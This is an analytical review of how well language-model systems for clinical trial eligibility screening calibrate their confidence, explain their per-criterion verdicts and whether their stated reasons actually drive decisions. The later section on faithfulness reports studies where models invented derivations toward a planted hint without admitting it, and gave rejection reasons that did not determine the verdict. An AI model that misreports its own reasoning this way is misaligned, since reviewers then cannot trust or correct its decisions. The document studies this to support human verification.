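Simple neural networks in the early 2000s usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, but by 2017 researchers had found that the larger networks then in use did not (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, 2025). Early chatbots were worse still at stating their confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested nine models available in 2024 on about 2,500 US medical licensing questions (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). GPT-3.5 typically stated a confidence of 100 and was right about 60% of the time. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the token probability.

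Other tests of older models had similar results. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), stated confidence barely changed as the questions got harder and accuracy fell. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence.

Models released in 2025 do better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the models received a second prompt to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

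| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE above zero by chance, so the skin result may be close to the best possible. The preventive-medicine result is too large to be explained by chance alone. A hospital that knows only a model's average calibration could therefore badly misjudge how reliable its confidence scores are for a particular kind of case.

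Language models still tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study covering several kinds of task, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) is closer to eligibility work because its two models checked papers against CONSORT, a list of items that a report of a randomised trial should contain. Both models were overconfident, especially when their confidence was high.

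Screening papers for a literature review is even closer to deciding patient eligibility, since each abstract has to meet written inclusion and exclusion criteria. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, had eight models return a decision and a confidence score for each of 821 abstracts. Claude Sonnet had the lowest ECE, 0.05, but it kept only 60 of the 191 papers that human screeners had sent on for full reading. In a second review of 7,741 abstracts, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.06 and kept 138 of 659. Most abstracts should be rejected, so a model that rejects nearly all of them is usually right, and its high confidence is then accurate on average. The same could happen with patients when few are eligible, so a hospital should calculate calibration separately for "eligible" and "ineligible" verdicts.

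When Godhwani and Benrimoh compared the same 821 decisions with the final set of 63 included papers, GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.40. The correct answer differed between the two comparisons for only 128 decisions, which could change the ECE by at most 0.16, so the two figures can't both measure the gap between confidence and correctness. The figures for the earlier stage are more plausible because they fit the models' accuracy.

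Adding a second model improved calibration in the smaller review. Grok 4 Fast alone had an ECE of 0.18, and GPT-5-nano alone had 0.25. When GPT-5-nano checked Grok's decisions and the researchers averaged the two models' confidence scores, the ECE fell to between 0.10 and 0.12.

### A hundred errors in a thousand cases

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 cases a confidence score of 0.9. About 900 of its decisions are right and about 100 are wrong, but the score doesn't show which. A reviewer who opens the records at random and takes ten minutes on each will spend about 100 minutes for every error she finds, and about 167 hours if she checks them all. The score also doesn't show her which criteria to check within a case. If the trial has 20 criteria, the errors are somewhere among 20,000 criterion verdicts.

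A score that better separated errors from correct decisions would let the reviewer check fewer cases. Another system might give 0.97 to 800 of the same cases and 0.62 to the other 200. It too is perfectly calibrated and makes 100 errors, but 76 of them are among the 200 low-scoring cases, whereas 200 cases chosen at random would contain about 20. Checking only the low-scoring cases would take the reviewer about 33 hours. She would still have to work through every criterion in each record, and she would miss the 24 errors in the other 800 cases.

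### Choosing which cases to open

Bentegeac and colleagues' results show what routing of this kind might achieve. They chose the cutoff for GPT-4o's token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Above it, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it. Their error rates imply that about 28% of the answers fell below the cutoff, and these included 87% of the errors. If a reviewer had instead relied on the confidence the model stated, they would have had to review about 38% of the answers to cover 74% of the errors. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the cutoffs on the same questions.

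How low a score should trigger a review depends on what an error costs. If the reviewer corrects every error in the cases she opens, a review is worth its cost when

1 − confidence > cost of a review / cost of an error

If preventing one wrong verdict is worth 20 reviews, the reviewer should open every case scored below 0.95. "Ineligible" verdicts usually need a higher threshold than "eligible" ones, because a patient wrongly ruled ineligible may never be looked at again.

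Calibration matters even if the ranking is good. Suppose the system in the example had scored its two groups 0.99 and 0.96 instead of 0.97 and 0.62. The reviewer could still start with the same 200 cases, but if she checked only cases scored below 0.95, she would see none of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues found an example of a badly placed threshold when they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev ranked eligible pairs above excluded ones about as well as TrialJev did. But at the obvious cutoff of 0.5, it called only 24% of the pairs eligible, when 56% were, and its accuracy was 63.9%. A correction fitted on 15 other patients raised accuracy to 81.3% without changing the model. The researchers also accidentally submitted 2,638 pairs to Jev twice. More than half got a different probability the second time, though only 23 crossed the cutoff.

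A reviewer can use confidence scores to order a queue without setting a threshold. When TrialJev ranked the candidate trials for each patient, the patient was eligible for an average of 9.4 of the top ten, compared with 5.9 in random order. Every candidate was already relevant to the patient's condition, so a real search would probably produce a weaker list. But for a coordinator who has time to read ten trials per patient, the ranking is a large benefit that unranked tables could not provide.

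Some tools let the user set the threshold. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for screening papers in which a language model gives each abstract a probability of inclusion, with reasons and quoted passages. The user moves a slider to see how many papers each threshold would keep. The reasons and passages stay on screen to help her check individual papers.

### Nine criteria out of ten

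A system that judges each criterion can combine its verdicts into a score. Jin and colleagues tried several ways to do this with TrialGPT. The simplest scores are the percentages of inclusion criteria that the patient meets, fails, or has too little information for, and the same three percentages for exclusion criteria. These percentages exclude criteria that don't apply to the patient.

A patient who meets nine of ten mandatory inclusion criteria and fails the tenth scores 90% and is ineligible. Another meets nine, with no information on the tenth, and also scores 90%, but may prove eligible after one blood test. A third meets all ten and scores 100%, but is ineligible because of an exclusion criterion. Averaging lets a strong result on one criterion make up for failure on another, which the trial's rules don't allow.

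TrialGPT's ranking formula also uses relevance and eligibility ratings that the language model generates after reading the criterion verdicts. The relevance rating caps the eligibility rating, so a trial with a relevance of 20 out of 100 can't get an eligibility rating above 20. Jin and colleagues tested how well each score identified trials that the patient should not enter. The share of inclusion criteria met had an AUROC of 0.677, the model's eligibility rating 0.790, and the full ranking formula 0.798.

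The ratings improve the ranking but make it somewhat harder to check. A reviewer can recalculate a percentage from the table, but she can't do the same for a rating of 65 that the model wrote. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes TrialMind, a paper-screening system that lets users see how its scores are calculated. It marks each criterion −1 (ineligible), 0 (uncertain) or 1 (eligible), and users can change how these marks are combined.

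If the system gives a probability for each criterion, multiplying them is better than averaging them, because a patient must satisfy every criterion to be eligible. Suppose a patient has a 0.99 chance of satisfying each of nine criteria and a 0.02 chance of satisfying the tenth. The average is 0.89. The product, which is the chance of satisfying all ten if the criteria are independent, is about 0.02.

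### A score for each criterion

An obvious compromise is to attach a confidence score to every row of the table. The lung-cancer patient's brain row might read "not excluded, 0.58", and a reviewer short of time would start there. Some systems already work roughly this way. Leach and colleagues prompt their model to give a reason for each determination and a level of certainty based on how clear and complete the patient's data are. The literature review *Safety and Efficacy of Vaccination During Lactation* used a model that scored each paper from 1 to 10 on every criterion and gave a rationale for each score. A person checked all of the model's decisions, so the scores did not reduce the amount of reading at that stage.

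*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) is the most direct test of such scores. It measured Jev's probabilities on individual criteria from the TrialGPT study and from two sets built on hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

| Criteria | Criteria judged | ECE | Scored 0.9 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 773 | 0.048 | 195 (25%) | 19 (9.7%) |
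| MIMIC-III | 322 | 0.097 | 174 (54%) | 20 (11.5%) |
| MIMIC-IV | 948 | 0.038 | 549 (58%) | 19 (3.5%) |

The scores are respectably calibrated, but they would save a reviewer less work than that suggests. Suppose she skips every row scored 0.9 or more in a trial with 20 criteria. At the TrialGPT rates, she skips five rows, which contain about one wrong verdict for every two patients. At the MIMIC-IV rates, she skips nearly twelve rows, which contain about two wrong verdicts for every five patients. The MIMIC-IV criteria were also simpler than real trial criteria. Many concerned a single condition, such as heart failure or an earlier stroke, and covered only part of what a trial protocol requires.

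Low scores can waste effort too. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose which items extracted from trial protocols people should check. The reviewers agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence, so most of the warnings were false alarms. They also agreed on all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. All five disagreements were therefore among the low-confidence items, but with so few items checked, the difference could be due to chance.

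A better source of confidence may be the reviewers' own past corrections. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this on a task with a similar structure. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of drugs whether a new line of therapy had begun. As with a list of criteria, one wrong decision spoiled the patient's result. The method groups similar decisions and estimates the chance that the model is wrong from how often clinicians have overturned it:

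chance of error = (overturned + 4 × prior) / (reviewed + 4)

The prior chance of error comes from how consistently clinicians decide that kind of case. If the prior is 0.2, weighted as four decisions, and clinicians have overturned 6 of 16 similar decisions, the estimated chance of error is (6 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.34, which gives a confidence of 0.66. A patient's score is the product of the confidences for all of that patient's decisions, and clinicians review the lowest-scoring patients first.

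In simulations, Oni and colleagues measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before errors remained in only 5% of the whole group. Clinicians would have to review 81.9% of patients if they chose at random, 62.2% if they used the model's stated confidence, and 44.6% if they used confidence based on past corrections. If they knew exactly which patients had errors, they would have to review 29.8%. Stated confidence helped, but past corrections helped much more, partly because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of decisions. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions and 34% of the model's errors.

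The simulation assumed that clinicians corrected every error in the patients they reviewed, so it doesn't show whether a low score on a decision would have helped them find an error. The method also needs a stock of reviewed decisions. Every decision starts with a confidence of 0.5, and the method first selects the patients with the longest histories. A new trial with unusual criteria would start the same way.

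## How experts grade the explanations

A per-criterion table helps a reviewer only if most of its rows are sound and the reviewer can spot the faulty ones. Several research teams have asked clinicians to check the rows against the patient's record and mark any errors. Most of these studies measure how often the rows are sound. Only one separates explanations of correct decisions from explanations of incorrect decisions, although a reviewer looking for errors depends on how the explanations of incorrect decisions read.

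### TrialGPT's rows

Jin and colleagues sampled 105 patient-trial pairs with about ten criteria each, which gave 1,015 rows from 53 patients. Three physicians judged GPT-4's explanation in each row, marked the sentences in the patient note that mattered, and labelled the criterion themselves. They then discussed their differences, and their consensus served as the correct answer.

By that standard, 87.8% of the explanations were correct, 9.66% partly correct and 2.56% incorrect. The labels matched the consensus in 87.3% of rows, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the individual physicians. This comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because each helped form the consensus. But about one row in eight had the wrong label, and if these errors were independent, only about 27% of the tables would have had every label right.

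The percentages imply 26 incorrect explanations and about 129 wrong labels, so at least 103 of the wrong labels came with an explanation that the physicians considered correct or partly correct. If the explanation states the facts correctly and only the label is wrong, a reviewer who compares the two can correct the label. Some of these mistakes also make little difference to the patient. For example, confusing "not enough information" with "not applicable" on an exclusion criterion does not rule the patient out.

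Jin and colleagues sorted the 26 outright errors by type.

| Type of error | What went wrong | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | The system answered "not enough information" when the note implied an answer | 30.7% (8) |
| Ambiguous labels | It confused "not enough information" with "not applicable" | 26.9% (7) |
| Missing medical knowledge | It failed to see that two terms meant the same thing, or that one was a subtype of the other | 15.4% (4) |
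| Unclassified | | 7 remaining |

For the lung-cancer patient, an error of medical knowledge would be failing to recognise adenocarcinoma as a non-small-cell cancer, which a clinically trained reviewer would notice quickly. The most common type of error is incorrect reasoning. In these eight cases, the system declined to draw a conclusion that the note supported, whereas in the patient's brain row it made the opposite mistake and treated missing information as favourable. Excessive caution takes up the reviewer's time, but it also directs her to the criterion that needs attention.

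Most of the incorrect explanations concerned criteria labeled "not included" or "not excluded", which usually require some inference. The system made far fewer mistakes when the patient clearly met an inclusion or exclusion criterion.

The physicians also checked the sentences TrialGPT cited. Of these, 90.1% were relevant (its precision), and TrialGPT cited 87.9% of all the relevant sentences (its recall). The combined score was 88.6%, within the physicians' range of 86.9% to 91.5%. Recall matters more for catching errors, because a reviewer who reads only the cited text will miss the relevant sentences TrialGPT left out, about one in eight.

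Those figures cover only the 405 rows where the note contained at least one relevant sentence. The other 610 rows, 60% of the sample, had nothing relevant to cite. The physicians could confirm this easily because the notes in this collection averaged 89 words. A screener with a real hospital record might need an hour to do the same.

### Sound explanations for wrong decisions

*Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* used longer, more realistic records. Its patients came from a public benchmark of people with diabetes, whose hospital notes averaged 2,711 words. GPT-4 judged each patient on 13 inclusion criteria and wrote a rationale for every decision. For each criterion, the researchers sampled 20 correct decisions and up to 20 incorrect ones, 486 in all. Two clinicians graded how accurately each rationale matched the record.

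| GPT-4's decision | Rationale correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

The paper combines the first two grades and reports "coherent" explanations for 97% of right decisions and 75% of wrong ones. The test was stricter than "coherent" might suggest, because the clinicians checked the rationale against the patient's notes, not just for internal consistency.

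To see what these figures mean for a reviewer, one also needs to know how often the system is right. The sample cannot supply that number, because the researchers deliberately included so many wrong decisions. If the system is right 90% of the time, then

P(right | coherent) = (0.90 × 0.97) / (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.75) ≈ 0.92

P(right | incoherent) = (0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.52

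A decision is only two percentage points more likely than average to be right if its explanation is coherent, but 38 points less likely if the explanation is incoherent. Incoherent explanations are rare, however. Among 1,000 decisions, 52 would have one, and 25 of those 52 decisions would be wrong. A reviewer who rechecked the 52 cases would find errors in almost half of them, compared with one in ten if she picked cases at random. She would still miss the other 75 errors, which all have coherent explanations.

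Also reopening the cases with partly correct rationales wouldn't help much. It would add 80 cases and find eight more errors, the same one-in-ten rate as random checking, because partly correct rationales were equally common among right and wrong decisions.

The result also depends on how accurate the system is.

| System is right | Right if explanation is coherent | Right if explanation is incoherent |
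|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 84% | 32% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 52% |
| 97% of the time | 98% | 80% |

When a system is very accurate, even its decisions with bad explanations are usually right. A reviewer who sees a bad explanation should therefore open the record before reversing the decision. At 97% accuracy, she would be wrong four times out of five if she reversed every such decision without checking.

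This calculation takes the benchmark's answers as correct, which is doubtful. The paper suggests that some of the "wrong" decisions may reflect errors in the benchmark or legitimate differences in clinical judgement. The two experts who labelled the benchmark had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a third of the supposed errors were in fact correct decisions with coherent explanations, the system's accuracy would be 93.3%, and its accuracy on decisions with coherent explanations would be 95.6%, which is still a small gain. A coherent explanation would be strong evidence that a decision is correct only if nearly all the well-explained errors were mistakes in the benchmark, and the study doesn't establish how many were.

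The common faults the clinicians recorded suggest why an explanation can read well and still mislead. When several notes mentioned a medication or laboratory value, GPT-4 sometimes used an outdated one, and someone reading only the row would not notice. The model also gave too much or too little weight to signs of heart disease, and a reader who sees only the signs it selected may accept its judgement. Mistakes about what language the patient spoke were also common but are probably easier to settle by asking.

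A system can also be accurate on a criterion overall while missing the patients who don't meet it. In a separate test of the same system on 86 patients, one criterion required patients to make their own medical decisions, and the prompt told GPT-4 to assume that they did unless a note stated otherwise. GPT-4 marked all 86 as meeting the criterion, including the three who did not, and was still 96.5% accurate. On a criterion about taking aspirin to prevent heart attacks, it identified 7 of the 18 patients who didn't qualify. To know which judgments to distrust, a hospital needs separate figures for patients who meet a criterion and patients who fail it.

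### Later systems

*TrialMatchAI* (Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching system built from open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Experts reviewed 950 randomly selected rows from synthetic patients. The labels correspond to TrialGPT's, but use "unclear" for "not enough information" and "irrelevant" for "not applicable".

| Inclusion criteria | Accuracy | Exclusion criteria | Accuracy |
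|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 88.8% | Violated | 89.7% |
| Not met | 91.1% | Not violated | 96.9% |
| Unclear | 94.2% | Unclear | 98.2% |
| Irrelevant | 97.4% | Irrelevant | 97.3% |

TrialMatchAI did worst on "met" and "violated", the labels that depend on positive evidence, whereas TrialGPT had done best on the equivalent labels. The studies used different models, patients and graders, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A hospital shouldn't assume that two systems will be weak on the same labels.

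The experts found only nine explanations out of 950 that did not match the patient's information, so invented facts account for few of the errors, at least on short notes. More often, the model seems to have used correct facts but misapplied the criterion. These errors are easier for a reviewer to catch because the passage and the criterion are in front of her, but she needs enough medical knowledge to see that they don't fit.

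Abdallah and colleagues then tested criteria about biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that determine whether some drugs are likely to work. Experts reviewed 100 inclusion criteria that the system had marked "met" for patients from a Dutch cancer study, and agreed with the system on 91. Because the sample included only criteria marked "met", the test could detect false matches but not qualifying biomarkers that the system had wrongly marked "not met". The records were also easier than real ones, because the researchers had rewritten the biomarker findings as new statements without identifying details, using Phi-4, the same model from which they built the system's eligibility checker.

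Two evaluations from 2026 used real records. Patel and colleagues tested TRIAGE, a system for cancer trials, on full health records and complete trial protocols. Research coordinators, whose job includes this kind of screening, reviewed 100 patient-trial pairs and made 1,770 judgements on individual criteria. They agreed with the system on 93.1%, and on 94.2% after a structured second review. That review resolved 10 of 25 initial disagreements in the system's favour. It is impossible to tell from agreement figures whether the coordinators corrected their own oversights or deferred to the system.

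This is probably the best evidence that criterion verdicts can stay accurate outside short synthetic notes. But each pair had about 18 criteria, so at the initial agreement rate of 93.1%, only about 28% of the tables would have been entirely right if the errors were independent. That rate also measures agreement only with the verdicts, since nobody graded the reasons behind them.

*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a small Mistral model with oncologists on 85 patients and 12 trials. The models judged every criterion separately, but the study reports accuracy mainly for the 341 patient-trial pairs. The models identified between 83.3% and 92.2% of the eligible pairs. The published columns for missed and wrongly accepted pairs appear to be swapped, because the percentages match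 the counts only if the models missed 14 to 30 of 180 eligible pairs and wrongly accepted 12 or 13 of 161 ineligible ones.

In the study, the models disagreed with the oncologists more often on criteria with more words or characters. They also had trouble deciding whether past medical events still mattered and whether a recent condition had resolved. They seldom failed on age, pregnancy or the location of metastases. A reviewer short of time could reasonably start with the longest criteria and those about the patient's history.

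In this study, missing information counted in the patient's favour, so a model could reject a patient only by judging that the patient failed at least one criterion. Each of the 14 to 30 wrong rejections must therefore contain at least one row that wrongly marks a criterion as failed, and a reviewer has a good chance of finding such an error in a per-criterion table. Claessens and colleagues also left out criteria they could not assess from the tumour-board reports, such as those on blood tests and life expectancy, but a working system would have to handle these criteria too. For one trial, they assessed only four inclusion criteria, 31% of its list.

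Some recent work grades whole trials instead of rows. For TrialGPT 2.0, Fang and colleagues asked clinicians to label 1,340 patient-trial pairs from 288 real cases according to whether they would recommend the trial. The top ten suggestions included at least one recommended trial in about 91% of cases. These labels are closer to what a clinic needs, because a doctor may have good reason not to recommend a trial for which the patient qualifies. But they don't show whether the rows for a recommended or rejected trial are correct. *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that evaluations of language models in medicine still emphasise accuracy on the final task and assess verification less consistently.

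### From a graded row to a caught error

The researchers asked the clinicians in these studies to judge whether an explanation was right, so they were looking for faults and had time to find them, while a screener is trying to get through a list of patients. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, nearly half of the sampled decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a screener would normally see. If a screener noticed six in ten of the incorrect rationales that the clinicians noticed, she would find 15 of the 100 errors in the earlier example instead of 25.

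Graders may also be too generous. A clinician who reads a fluent reason before forming an opinion may accept a verdict that she would not have reached alone. Studies could test for this by asking her to judge the criterion before showing her the system's answer. The clinician ratings of VERDICT in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* bear more directly on a separate question, whether the stated reason actually produced the verdict.

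High grades can also make a system look more useful to a reviewer than it is, because most of the explanations are for verdicts that were already correct. Jin and colleagues claimed in their first manuscript that their work supported the position that these systems should empower human recruiters. An anonymous referee replied in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2024) that nothing in the manuscript supported this, and suggested writing instead that the work did not justify excluding human recruiters. The published paper uses almost exactly that wording.

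A more informative study would give readers only the wrong verdicts, without the record, and ask whether they could tell from the row that something was wrong. None of these studies reports that share. The nearest figure comes from the 486 rationales, where clinicians who had the record found some fault with 33% of those attached to wrong decisions. The true share of visible errors could be higher, because some of the remaining two-thirds may have stated facts that visibly contradicted the decision, and others may have been errors in the benchmark. It could also be lower for readers without the record.

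If only a third of errors are visible, a table helps less than in the earlier example with 20 criteria. With the other assumptions unchanged, review raises the chance of an entirely correct table from 54% to 64%, compared with 70% in that example.

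## Whether the stated reasons drive the decision

An expert can grade a stated reason as correct even if the system rejected the patient for a different reason. Suppose a system calls the lung-cancer patient ineligible because his creatinine clearance is 52 and the trial requires at least 60. Anyone can confirm both numbers. But the decision may have been based on an old diagnosis in the record, with the clearance cited only because it was a plausible justification. Reading the table more carefully would not reveal the mismatch.

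An experiment could show whether the stated reason drove the verdict. A tester changes the clearance from 52 to 72, leaves the rest of the record alone and runs the system again. If the clearance ruled the patient out, the verdict should change to "eligible". *Position* (2026) describes the general method, which is to alter the factors that a model's reasoning presents as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Other tests delete text instead of altering it, as *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) does with clinical questions. Deletion works less well for eligibility decisions because a patient with no recorded clearance neither meets nor fails the criterion. The verdict then depends on the missing-information rule, which determines how to decide a criterion when the record lacks the information needed.

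### Removing the grounds for rejection

The most direct test on trial matching comes from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, published in September 2026. It covered five language-model matchers, including TrialGPT, on synthetic patient notes. For each rejection:

1. The researchers took the grounds for rejection from the matcher's output, usually with the help of another language model.
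2. GPT-5 edited the patient's record as little as possible, so that those grounds no longer applied.
3. GPT-5, under a different prompt, checked that the edit removed the grounds, left other relevant facts alone, created no new reason for rejection and made clinical sense. The researchers discarded edits that failed.
4. The same matcher judged the edited record.

The score is the share of valid edits that reversed the verdict:

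flip rate = verdicts that change to "eligible" / edited records that pass the check

All the matchers ran on GPT-4.1 except where the table lists another model. The last column shows the flip rate corrected using a clinician's audit of the edits.

| Matcher | Valid edited records | Flip rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons through each criterion, then decides | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
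| TrialGPT with a fixed rule for the overall verdict | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Reasons through each criterion, then decides (GPT-5) | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| Single verdict, plus a list of changes that would reverse it | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Single verdict with a short rationale | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| Matcher from *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% |

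More than a third of even the best matcher's rejections remained unchanged after the stated reasons for them were removed. Asking a model directly what would reverse its decision raised the reversal rate by only nine points.

The audit covered 118 edited records, including 15 made for VERDICT, the paper's own system. A clinician who did not know which matcher had produced the grounds, or whether its verdict had changed, judged 93 of the records valid (roughly 80%). The clinician was a coauthor, however, and the samples are small. TrialGPT's corrected rate rests on 16 records and could plausibly lie anywhere from 41% to 61%. The flip rates also depend on which model edits the records. When GPT-4.1 both made and checked the edits, the rates for the GPT-4.1 matchers fell by 7 to 13 points, though their order stayed the same. Since the benchmark has only 552 patient-trial pairs, some pairs seem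 to have supplied several edited records, which makes the rates look more precise than they are.

A matcher can be right to reject a patient again after the edit. Suppose the lung-cancer patient had also received earlier drug treatment that made him ineligible, but the system mentioned only his clearance. He would still be ineligible with his clearance raised to 72, so both rejections would be correct. The listed checks cover new grounds for rejection created by an edit, but not other grounds the patient already had. The test therefore penalises an incomplete list of reasons as well as a false one. That is fair to a patient who wants to know what would get him into the trial, but a reviewer needs only one good reason to confirm a rejection.

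For TrialGPT, the researchers computed the overall verdict from the labels, using the permissive rule, so a disconnect between labels and verdict cannot explain the failures. The model may have kept a label after the fact behind it changed, or newly failed the patient on another criterion, or the researchers' extraction step may have missed one of the failing rows. If the model kept the label, then a row's label does not reliably depend on the passage printed beside it, which should worry anyone reading such a table.

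The zero-shot matcher's very low score may partly reflect how the researchers identified its reasons. They counted only failures that the record positively supported and excluded criteria that the record left undetermined. If the matcher rejected patients partly because information was missing, editing the documented failures would not have changed its decisions.

The paper tested only patients whom a matcher had first called ineligible. The reverse test would lower an eligible patient's clearance from 72 to 52 and check whether the system's answer changes. A system that answers "met" at 72, 52 and 32 is not comparing the number with the threshold. This test would be a good way to find errors like the one in the original lung-cancer table, where the system quoted 52 and labelled the criterion "met".

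The test also lacks a control. Any change to a record might alter a model's answer, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the grounds for rejection. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) added a control to a similar experiment with six small open models. Each model chose between candidates described in short profiles and said what a rejected one lacked. In one case, one model ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Adding a sentence that gave a year of death switched the model's choice to that film, but adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not.

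Over 387 such cases, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Where only one of the two changed the choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often. But the same comparison showed no clear effect with three other models, or with six candidates instead of four. The statistically strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to one the model had never mentioned. The trial matcher tests had no similar control, so we can't tell how many of those reversals an irrelevant edit would also have produced.

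Rastogi also found that about 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact listed as missing. A reader can at least catch these errors by checking the profile.

### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

In other experiments, researchers plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work from 2025 in which prompts included the correct answer as a hint. The models often invented a derivation that led to the hinted answer and did not acknowledge the hint. Similarly, a doctor's remark that a patient is "probably not a trial candidate" might settle the verdict, while the reasons in the table concern his kidneys.

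The evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the right answer. A model needs little or no written reasoning to compare 52 with 60, so the stated reason may have the least to do with the verdict in the simplest rows, though these are also the easiest to check.

Larger models seem to be better at identifying what would change their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to reverse their own prediction, and the share of edits that succeeded rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. However, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models' edits usually reverse the prediction but go much further than necessary, which can mislead. An explanation might correctly state that the model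 would accept the lung-cancer patient with a clearance of 90, but a patient who reached 65 would then wrongly conclude that he still had no chance.

None of the trial matchers in the reversal test used a model released in 2026, so current models could have higher rates. But GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4.1 with the same criterion-by-criterion approach, so a newer model doesn't necessarily score higher.

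### Letting a solver decide

Another approach takes the decision away from the language model. In VERDICT, the model reads the trial and the patient's record, and a logic solver computes the verdict. For the lung-cancer trial, the model would translate the six criteria into something like this:

eligible = (age ≥ 18) and (non-small-cell cancer) and (self-caring) and (clearance ≥ 60) and not (brain metastases) and not (earlier treatment)

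It would then search the record for each condition's value. Five count as observed, including the clearance of 52. The brain condition counts as imputed if the hospital's policy treats unmentioned metastases as absent, and as unresolved if no policy applies.

The solver next searches for values of the unresolved conditions that would make the patient eligible. None exist, because 52 is below the required 60 whatever a brain scan shows, so the verdict is "ineligible". The mistake in the original table, where the system quoted 52 and answered "met", cannot happen at this step. However, the model could still misread the record and pass on 72, and the solver would then reach the wrong verdict through valid logic.

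A second solver keeps the trial's criteria fixed and finds the fewest changes to the patient's values that would reverse the decision. Here, only the clearance has to change. A language model then writes the result in plain English and gives the trial's requirement, "at least 60", because the exact number the solver picks is arbitrary.

The list of assumptions can include conditions that don't affect the decision, because the solver assigns a value to every unresolved condition. Suppose the protocol accepts a clearance of at least 60, or at least 45 without the drug cisplatin. For a patient with a clearance of 72, it makes no difference whether he will receive cisplatin, but the cisplatin plan could still appear among the assumptions. A coordinator who checked every item would make some unnecessary telephone calls.

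Within the formula, changing the conditions that VERDICT names always reverses the decision. With real text, the model must reread the edited record and may interpret it differently. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* applied the same reversal test to VERDICT, and 84.3% of the verdicts changed, or 80.9% after correction. This is higher than for any other matcher. However, the clinician accepted only 7 of VERDICT's 15 audited edits, and the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 95%.

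VERDICT is also somewhat more accurate. On the 552 pairs, with GPT-4.1, 90.2% of its verdicts matched the reference labels, compared with 87.9% for the single-verdict matcher, 82.8% for the zero-shot matcher and 59.2% for TrialGPT with the fixed rule. The lead over the single-verdict matcher could be chance. A panel of five GPT-5 prompts produced the reference labels. A clinician checked 32 of them, mostly chosen from cases where the matchers disagreed with the panel or each other, and at first disagreed with 15. On second reading, the clinician called ten of these ambiguous, accepted the panel's label on four and still disagreed on one.

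On a second benchmark of 363 human-labeled pairs, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini was right 83.8% of the time, compared with about 73% for the solver-based system in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025). A solver alone is evidently not enough. In the earlier system, the model often has to infer likely values missing from the patient's description, and it explains them in code comments. VERDICT keeps inferred values separate from observed ones.

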